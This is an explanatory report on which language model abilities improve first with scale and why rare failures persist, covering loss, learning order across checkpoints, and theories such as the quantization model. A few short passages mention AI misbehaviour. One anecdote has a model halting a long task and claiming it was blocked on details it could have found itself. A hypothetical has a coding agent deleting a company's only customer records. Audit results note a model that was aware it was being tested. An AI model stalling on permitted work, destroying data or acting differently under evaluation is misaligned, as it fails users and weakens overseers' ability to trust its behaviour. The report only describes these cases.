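# Which Language Model Capabilities Improve First with Scale, and Which Failures Persist

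## What does it mean for an ability to come early or a failure to persist?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. One of the main ways developers improve these models is by increasing their scale, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in training. The improvement is uneven. Even quite small models write grammatical sentences, while mistakes such as miscounting the objects in a photograph or inventing a fact become less common as models grow but still occur in models that can do research mathematics. Both the order in which abilities appear and the errors that persist affect how much anyone can conclude from a model's average test score.

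### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models process text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the training task with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty depends only on the probability it gave to "chocolate".

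Measured in bits, the penalty for one token is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of one half pays 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, and one in a thousand costs about 10. The average over a whole text is the loss, which Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes in essentially this form:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

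Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. A lower loss is better. AI companies often publish the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits.

Greene shows that anyone who has the model can store a text losslessly in about as many bits as the model's total penalty on it, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

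If developers keep the type of model and the data fixed and spend more computation, with a sensible balance between parameters and data, the loss falls smoothly along a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is the computation, $E$ is the unpredictability of the text that no model can remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results. The loss falls without jumps, and every tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the loss above $E$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for instance, that fraction is about 11 percent at every scale.

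Average loss can fall smoothly without showing which predictions improved, though. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and a model's loss is 0.1 bits on each of 99 common tokens and 10 bits on one rare token. Its average loss is 0.199 bits per token. Halving the loss on the rare token raises that token's probability from about one in a thousand to one in 32. Halving the loss on every common token instead raises the probability of each from about 93 to 97 percent. Either change lowers the average to about 0.15, but the first gives the model a real chance of producing a name or number that it almost never produced before, while the second makes it slightly more likely to produce tokens it already usually got right.

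Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a more extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it is otherwise. So knowing a model's loss is not enough to tell which abilities it has, and forecasting test scores from loss is a separate and harder problem.

### Pretraining, post-training and test-time reasoning

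Pretraining is the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting model predicts documents and is a poor assistant. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, where the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge,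 and the surrounding software (the "harness", which supplies tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge. This is a useful first approximation, but it probably understates the role of post-training, since working through a hard problem takes skill as well as recall.

Test-time reasoning happens after training is over and doesn't change the model's parameters. It is extra computation that a model uses before it answers, typically to write out intermediate steps, try an approach and check it. OpenAI sells this as an option. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* covers an interview whose topics include two versions of GPT-5.5. The "Pro" version uses more computation per question, takes longer and is more likely to be right.

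Pretraining loss does not reflect either of these later steps. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. A model with lower loss can even score worse. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic had released.

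### Three things that people call scale

When someone claims that an ability "comes with scale", they could have any of three comparisons in mind.

**Progress within one training run.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one shows what the model learned first. The number of parameters stays fixed, and most of the training recipe usually does too.

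Within one model family, a developer trains several models of different sizes on the same or very similar data, with the same methods. Scaling laws describe comparisons between such models, which are the cleanest test of what size alone does.

Most users who say that models have got better are comparing successive generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those two models came out almost three years apart and differ in data, post-training and test-time reasoning, and perhaps in size as well.

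A finding from one of these comparisons need not hold in another, largely because a new generation changes so much at once, especially the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for very large models, so the ratio may not hold for the models people actually use. Still, if a new dataset contains far more mathematics than the old one, a model can learn mathematical skills at a size where its predecessor had none, and the order in which abilities appeared in the older family no longer applies.

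Post-training also changes between model generations. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, with the loss of the underlying pretrained model held equal, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6.9 points per year of release date. That is roughly half the pace of the best open models overall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more computation at answer time, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. This makes the gain hard to break down further, because comparing one generation with the next cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

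Even loss does not follow a single curve across model generations. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on one fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's products still improved during the slow period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The same post adds that a flat stretch in the published curve might be partly an artifact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and losses per token are not directly comparable when the tokens differ.

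A failure that is equally common in the small and large models of one family may disappear in the next generation because the developer added training examples aimed at it. A failure that shrank with size may also come back if a new round of post-training accidentally rewards it. An ability that appears late in one training run does not necessarily need a bigger model, since training the small one for longer might have been enough.

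### The strongest models in late 2026

As of the start of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. 机器之心 reports that both companies have stronger models in internal use or testing.

The clearest sign of what such systems can do is in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed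 it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

Three days before the Riemann announcement, Willison (2026) relayed a complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra from Theo Browne, who had tried it before release. Browne found that on long tasks the model could manage many subagents (helper processes that each take a piece of the job) pretty well. But when he asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds, it stopped after two hours and reported that it was blocked. The missing information was which of two numbered video files one of its own internal reviewers wrote to, which no user could have known. A new employee who could run a team for two hours would not normally ask a customer that question. This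 is one anecdote, about a different company's model from the one behind the Riemann proof, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Early gains and persistent failures

An early gain is an ability for which small models already get near-perfect average scores across most kinds of text. One example is matching a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are on the table" rather than "the keys is". If a small model wrote clean news prose but garbled every contract, it would have made an early gain only in the grammar of news.

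A persistent failure is an error that models still make at a measurable rate even though their average score on the same kind of task is high. Suppose a model counts the chairs correctly in 97 out of 100 photographs, and the other three are not obviously harder. Unlike a model that cannot count at all, this one has the ability but sometimes fails to use it. A model can therefore score very well on a test and still be unreliable on easy questions.

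A failure can "persist" in four ways, and each needs a different response. The figures below are invented and show errors per 10,000 attempts at the same task as training computation grows.

| Pattern | Starting model | 10 times the computation | 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate falls slowly | 300 | 238 | 189 |
| The rate stays level | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The rate grows | 300 | 360 | 432 |
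| The error becomes rarer but is just as bad | 300 | 30 | 3 |

*The rate falls slowly.* The invented figures in this row follow a power law with an exponent of 0.1, so halving the error rate takes about a thousand times the computation. Someone with enough money and time could rely on scale, but most people would do better to look for another fix. Real measurements of four Claude models, which Anthropic post-trained in the same batch, also show a gentle slope. 机器之心 reports that in automated audits for misbehaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

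*The rate stays level.* More scale does not help when the failure has another cause. If a model's training text ends in June, adding parameters will not supply the winner of a July election. A model that guesses without a way to look up the answer will fail at much the same rate at any size. The remedy is newer data, a search tool, or training the model to say when it lacks the information.

Some failures become more frequent as models of the same kind get larger, which researchers call inverse scaling. This can happen when a larger model gets better at something that interferes with the task. For example, if a user supplies a famous quotation with one word deliberately changed and asks for an exact copy, a model that has memorised the original more firmly may be more likely to "correct" that word.

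*The error becomes rarer but is just as bad when it happens.* This pattern concerns the damage each error does, so it can occur whether the error rate falls slowly or quickly. If a coding agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, the company's loss is the same even if the previous model did so a hundred times as often. The total number of errors can also rise while the rate falls. If a new model makes the mistake a tenth as often but people give it thirty times as many jobs, there will be three times as many deletions. Users may also check its work less after seeing it succeed so often.

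## In what order do models learn grammar, facts and reasoning?

Broadly, models learn grammar first, recall of facts later and multistep reasoning last, though how firm that order is depends a good deal on how each test defines success. Researchers study the order by giving the same test to a series of checkpoints from one training run and noting where the score rises. Most of these studies use models far smaller than those people talk to in late 2026, because small models are cheap to train and their checkpoints are often public.

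### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

A model early in training can't answer questions about grammar, since it can't yet answer questions at all. Linguists get around this with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" form such a pair. The researcher computes the probability that the model assigns to each whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

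$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, which means a lower total penalty in bits. Guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard collection of pairs. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked the acceptable sentence 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for individual people. A 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to five words, scored 61.2 percent.

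GPT-2's scores on individual grammar rules varied widely around its average. It scored 99.6 percent on matching words like "themselves" to their subjects ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself"), slightly above the human score. It scored 70.6 percent on rules about where a question word can come from ("Which bikes is John fixing?", not "Which is John fixing bikes?"), compared with 84.9 percent for people.

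A program generates the BLiMP sentences from templates, and some are strange, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally strange, so the comparison is still fair. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also objects that the sentences have little structural variety. This is probably the more serious problem, because one shortcut may work on a thousand sentences of the same shape. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues tested a model that uses only word frequencies and ignores context. It scored 100 percent on 7 of the 67 sets and zero on 8 others. A high score on one set is therefore weak evidence of grammar, though a high average over all 67 is much harder to get this way.

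### From word frequencies to syntax

The word a model predicts after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on what it has learned. A model that has learned only word frequencies will predict a common word such as "the". One that has learned which words follow which will use "cabinet" and may predict "is". Only a model that has learned some syntax will connect the verb to "keys" and favor "are".

Models' predictions roughly follow word frequencies first, then loosely follow the frequencies of word pairs, and later become more sensitive to context. Chang and Bergen (2021) found this order in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, where they trained four small models of different designs and tested each at about 200 points in training. Word frequency also explained more than 90 percent of the variation in when the models learned particular words, compared with about 1 percent in children.

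The pattern has held up in newer and larger models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers, the standard design, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, predictions most resembled single-word frequencies first, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Larger models ended up further from the short-sequence predictions. Because the designs differ so much, the text and the prediction task are more likely causes than the network's design.

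Models can learn syntax abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. Parts of the network first began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and BLiMP accuracy jumped soon afterwards. When Chen and colleagues penalised this linking during training, accuracy did not jump, so the links seem to have been necessary for learning the grammar.

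The claim that models learn syntax in the first fifth of training also comes mainly from masked models. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and tested 62 checkpoints over a million updates. One set of tests used simple classifiers to read parts of speech and other grammatical labels from the model's internal activations. The model made 97 percent of its total improvement on these tests within the first 20 percent of training.

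The model improved more slowly on tests of facts and common sense. On most of them, it needed more than half of its training to reach 97 percent of its best score. It made little or no progress on many of the reasoning tests. When asked which of two objects is larger, it stayed at chance. On a test with sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns", where the choices run from "never" to "always", it scored best before any training.

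The 97 percent figure is relative to RoBERTa's own final level, so it shows when the model stopped improving at grammar, not how much grammar it got right. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a next-token model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens. It reached roughly 80 percent on BLiMP within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly improved, even though it was still well below the human score. On a collection of other simple language tasks, it kept improving until the end of the run.

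Cheng and colleagues also found that models with the same loss can still differ in this way. They first trained one copy of the model on formal logic and another on strings of matched brackets, then trained both on the same ordinary text. Both finished with a perplexity of 11.074, but the first averaged 87.4 percent on the simple tasks and the second averaged 80.3 percent.

### Do different models learn grammar in the same order?

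Language models mostly learn grammatical constructions in the same order. Choshen and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with different random starting points, sizes and training texts. When they compared two sizes at the same perplexity, the correlation between their scores on the 67 BLiMP grammar test sets was above 0.9. Two models were most alike when their average scores matched, even if one had needed much more training. A model's average score is therefore a good guide to which constructions it has learned.

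However, some constructions never improved beyond chance, and a few got worse. In one BLiMP set about pronouns, a model can get a perfect score by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself". The models did well on this set early in training, when their predictions were still close to those from simple word counts, and then their scores fell. An early high score can therefore come from a shortcut that the models later stop using.

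Models can still misapply rules they learned early when a sentence is unusual. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that models match verbs to subjects less accurately when the verb is rare or the subject is far away. Error rates passed 30 percent for rare verbs in grammatical but meaningless sentences. These results predate the current generation of models, but they show that a model can have good average accuracy on subject-verb agreement and still make many errors on uncommon words.

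### The implicit curriculum

Grammar, facts and reasoning are broad categories. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual skills instead. Its implicit curriculum hypothesis is that skills appear in a stable order across models, and that a combined skill appears after its component skills, even though nobody arranges the training text from easy to hard.

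Liu and colleagues wrote 91 tasks, 53 of them simple and 38 composite. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", while a composite task chains several operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Only an exact match counted as correct. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, although the Pythia runs stop at 300 billion. They said a task had "emerged" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80 percent in the main comparison.

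The order was approximately as follows.

| Position | Kind of task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Early | Simple string operations | b | B |
| Early | Extracting a fact from a passage | A short passage about Alice giving Bob some apples, then a question about who got them | Bob |
| Middle | Logic | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is the ground wet? | yes |
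| Middle | Simple world knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Late | Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

Models learn to find a fact in a passage in the prompt early, and to recall one from training later. Multistep reasoning comes last, but models learn some logic fairly early, so not every task that involves an inference has to wait until then.

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. This is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged .81 and ranged from .64 to .93. The correlation was .87 between Crystal, which had a lot of code in its training data, and Amber, which had mostly ordinary language, so the order seems to stay similar even when the data differs quite a lot.

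The paper reports this mean for 45 pairs of models. Its text lists only nine models, which make 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which brings the total to 45. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the mean of the table is .82 without the tenth model.

The choice of threshold matters more. In a separate analysis of the nine models, the mean was .86 with a threshold of 50 percent accuracy and .79 when a task had to stay above 80 percent for three checkpoints in a row. When Liu and colleagues used a relative threshold, a fraction of each model's best score, the mean fell to about .5. For OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-1.4B, it was below .1.

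Their explanation is that a relative threshold can count a model as competent when it isn't. Suppose one model's accuracy on a translation task never exceeds 10 percent, while another's reaches 90. With a threshold of half the best score, the first passes at 5 percent and the second only at 45. This is a reasonable defence of fixed thresholds, but every model will tend to reach a fixed threshold later on harder tasks. Tasks that a model never learns also share last place in its ranking, so two models that fail at the same tasks will look more similar. The .81 may therefore partly reflect that the same tasks are hard for different models, and not only a shared path through training.

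Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts, doing so in 54 of 76 cases (71 percent). In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. A composite that emerged at the same checkpoint as a part counts as being in order, which makes the test somewhat lenient when there are only about 20 checkpoints.

All three complete reversals involved giving a first letter. The simple version may simply have been harder than the composites, because it asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word.

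**Can the learning curve of an unseen task be predicted?** Liu and colleagues tried this with 26 of the composite tasks. For most of the models, they represented each task by the average of the model's internal activations at the end of prompts that it answered correctly. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy at training step $t$ from the curves of the other tasks:

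$$\hat{a}_c(t)=\sum_{j} w_j\,a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at that step. The weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the tasks' activations are and stay fixed throughout training.

The average R² for each model ranged from .68 to .84. In this study R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a prediction with the right shape gets a high R² even if it is too high or too low. The average error in accuracy ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. Predictions based only on the simple tasks had larger errors in every model. For OLMo-2 13B, the average error rose from 10 points to 24, even though R² improved slightly, from .84 to .86. So performance on the simple tasks was a good predictor of when a combination would improve, but a much weaker predictor of how good it would get.

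The method also needs some correct answers to a task before it can represent that task, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill but can't forecast a skill the model doesn't have yet.

Models scored near zero throughout training on most composite tasks that involve reversal, such as turning "run" into "gninnur". Liu and colleagues left these flat curves out of the prediction test. The place of these tasks in the order is unknown because the models studied never learned most of them.

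### How the wording of a test can make an ability look late

A model can also fail a test because it misinterprets the question. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (OpenAI, 2020) tested models of different sizes from the GPT-3 family on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave neither correct answer a significant probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions. Only the largest gave Washington for the first and John Adams for the second.

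OpenAI's researchers described "phases of learning", in which a model first learns that a question is about a president and later that "first" and "second" refer to different people. They also found that the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased, so the apparent stages depend partly on how the answers are scored.

nost (2021), a blogger also known as nostalgebraist, doubted that a model needed billions of parameters for something as basic as the order of the presidents. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft, nost replaced the questions with a list of presidents and their dates in office. The test was whether GPT-2 models could predict the first token of each new name from the list so far. The smaller ones gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses. They had some information about the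 order that OpenAI's question had not brought out.

The two tests are not equivalent, though, because the list shows the model what kind of answer to give and rules out most of the earlier presidents by naming them. Such lists are also common online, so a model could continue one from memory without being able to say who the second president was. nost expected the results to change with other prompts. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that failing OpenAI's question didn't show that a model knew nothing about the order of the presidents.

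nost's broader argument is that a score on a prompt mixes two abilities: working out what the user wants and actually doing it. As models grow, both improve, and people tend to credit the whole gain to the second. In one example that nost relays from another blogger, janus, GPT-3 was translating from French to English without any sample translations. When it failed, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. It produced a blank line or another French phrase. Sample translations helped largely by making the task clear, since nobody learns French from a few dozen sentences.

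*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) measured the effect of wording by testing 230 simple facts in six formats at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The formats included open questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and judging whether a statement is true. Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" and can answer multiple-choice questions about many other facts. If it stores each fact in one place, it should also be able to pick Paris from a list.

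In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the fact had not appeared in the new format by the expected checkpoint. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the rate was 50.3 percent. The rate depends on how confident a model must be before a fact counts as known. Under a stricter standard, the larger model's rate fell to 33.5 percent, though on a smaller set of combinations.

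Elhelo and colleagues also found that facts a model could first produce itself, for example by filling in a blank, generally appeared in the other formats too, but this was often not true of facts it could first only recognise, for example in a multiple-choice question. Using a multiple-choice test to determine when a model learned a fact can therefore give a point in training when the model still could not state it unprompted.

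## Why are common patterns learned first and rare ones late?

Training lowers the average loss, and a pattern that appears in nearly every sentence affects that average far more than one that appears once in a long book. Most explanations of the learning order start from this fact, but they differ on how much later rare patterns are learned and whether a small model can learn them at all.

### Glaring errors that hardly affect the loss

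Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a model learns as its loss falls, with loss measured in bits per character instead of per token. A model that has learned nothing assigns equal probability to all 256 values of a byte, so its loss is 8 bits per character. The later figures are rough illustrations and do not come from a single training run.

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss (bits per character) |
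|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how to spell and punctuate them | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur near each other | Just under 3 |
| Enough syntax for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and recognisable genres | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | 0.7 |

The human figure is uncertain. Branwen also quotes a 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which Claude Shannon made by asking people to guess the next character of a text.

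Models learn letter frequencies first, and this produces the largest and fastest drop in loss, because every character in the training text is evidence about them. Learning vocabulary takes longer, since there are many thousands of words and any one may be missing from a dozen samples in a row. After that, each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before.

Suppose a text requires a choice between "he" and "she" once every 50 characters. A model that guesses at random gives the right word a probability of one half, so each choice adds 1 bit to its total loss, an average of 0.02 bits per character. Readers would notice the mistake in Branwen's example, where Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things", but a model that always got such pronouns right would have almost the same loss as one that guessed.

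Contradictions across a longer passage affect the average loss even less. If a story depends on whether someone is alive or dead once every 10,000 characters, guessing adds 1 bit each time, or 0.0001 bits per character. Learning the letter frequencies reduced the loss by about 3 bits per character, which is 30,000 times as much. A model that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that guesses. If it gives the right word a probability of one in a thousand, it adds about 10 bits each time, or 0.001 bits per character, which is still far less than the reduction from learning letter frequencies.

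GPT-3 made errors of this kind. nost quotes a sample in which it invented the plot of a Harry Potter film. Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, and Harry later wakes up to find Dumbledore in the hospital wing. Most of the sentences are fine on their own.

Branwen argues that the last fractions of a bit of loss are the most valuable to remove, because the remaining errors take reasoning or common sense to avoid. That is plausible for some errors, but much of the remaining loss may come from obscure names and facts. Branwen also considered that a model might use up its capacity on surface detail like this and never learn anything deeper.

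### The quantization model

Branwen's account explains why some patterns come first, but not why the total loss falls along a smooth power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that both have the same cause. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A piece could be a fact, a rule or a small algorithm, and the model either has it or doesn't. In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one piece, and models learn the pieces in order from most to least often needed.

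The other assumption is that these frequencies follow a power law. The share of predictions that need piece number $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a prediction costs $b$ bits if the model lacks the piece it needs and $a$ bits if the model has it. Once the model has learned the first $n$ pieces, its average loss is

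$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above its floor $a$ is a power law in the number of pieces learned. The model learns each piece in a jump, but there are so many small jumps that the average looks smooth.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, a model with $N$ parameters can hold a number of pieces proportional to $N$, so the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Suppose also that a model needs the same number of examples, $\tau$, to learn each piece. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_n$ examples of piece $n$, so the model learns the pieces for which $D\,p_n$ is at least $\tau$. The number of these pieces grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

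The exponent for data is smaller because each new piece is rarer than the last. When $\alpha = 1$, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many pieces, but learning them takes a hundred times as much data.

Real exponents are much lower. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for model size across the first six Pythia models, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. With that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,000 times as many parameters. In the quantization model, the loss above the floor is proportional to the share of predictions that need a piece the language model lacks. If the quantization model is right, scale alone removes rare failures very slowly.

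Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones, without being told which three. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average loss fell smoothly.

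The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. Predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. They can explain this if most predictions draw on many pieces, though they concede that a simpler theory might treat learning as gradual from the start. They also tried to find the pieces by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters training would change to predict them better. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but is not a strict test of it.

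Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide newer support in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the data as often as was useful. Extra data helped the larger models more. The usual scaling law, Chinchilla, predicts that it helps small and large models equally, because the law has separate terms for parameters and data. A law based on the quantization model allows for the difference, because a small model runs out of capacity before it runs out of new things to learn. This law's typical error was 0.0125 (in natural-logarithm units), compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla. A version of it with an adjustable transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.0080.

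These models and datasets are small, and a good fit to the total loss can't show that knowledge comes in separate pieces. Xu and colleagues note that another group had derived the same scaling behaviour from a different theory.

### Why a small model may never learn a rare task

Michaud and colleagues assume that every piece of knowledge takes the same amount of capacity to store, and that a model keeps each piece once it has learned it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examine what happens when common and rare tasks must share the same parameters.

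Ordinary scaling laws suggest that more data can lower a small model's loss only so far. They usually contain one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the dataset grows. Unlimited data removes only the second term, so a sufficiently large model trained on a finite dataset can reach a loss that the small model never will. Huang and colleagues treat this as motivation rather than proof, because the power laws may not hold for unlimited data.

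To find out what the small model misses, they analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has a number of features, which are aspects of the input that the network must represent to give the right answer. The network's width is the number of features it can hold. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

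where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of its $j$th feature, meaning how much of the task's error that feature removes.

In an example with two tasks, one makes up 95 percent of the training data and the other 5 percent. In both tasks, the $j$th feature has importance $1/j^2$, so the first has importance 1 and the second 0.25.

| Rank | Task | Feature | Frequency × importance |
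|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | First | 0.95 |
| 2 | Common | Second | 0.2375 |
| 3 | Common | Third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common | Fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare | First | 0.05 |
| 6 | Common | Fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps four features of the common task and none of the rare one. It removes about 87 percent of the error on the common task and 0 percent on the rare task. The average over the whole mixture is still 82 percent, which is high despite the lack of progress on the rare task. At width 5, the network gains the first feature of the rare task and removes 61 percent of the error there. It doesn't gain the second until width 10.

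The narrow network would learn four of the rare task's features if it trained on that task alone, so the task is not too hard for it. More training on the same mixture wouldn't help, because the ranking of features by utility would stay the same. If the rare task made up 6 percent of the data instead of 5, its first feature would have a utility of 0.06, compared with 0.05875 for the common task's fourth, and the width-4 network would learn the rare feature instead.

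Huang and colleagues checked the theory by training networks of different widths on 32 such tasks. The tasks each network learned closely matched the prediction, and training up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

The ranking describes where training ends up, but how a network gets there depends on gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. A task produces strong gradients only while the network still makes errors on it that it could reduce. A wide network soon learns most of the common task's features, so examples of that task stop changing it much.

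In a narrow network, the common task keeps producing strong gradients. An example of the rare task moves the parameters a little in the right direction, but the next few hundred common examples move them back before another rare example arrives. In the example above, a network of width 4 may briefly learn the rare feature, but will eventually replace it with the common task's fourth feature, which reduces the average loss by more.

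To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch to keep the total number the same. Narrow networks lost nearly all of what they learned from each batch before the next one arrived, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more.

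### Rare tasks in real language models

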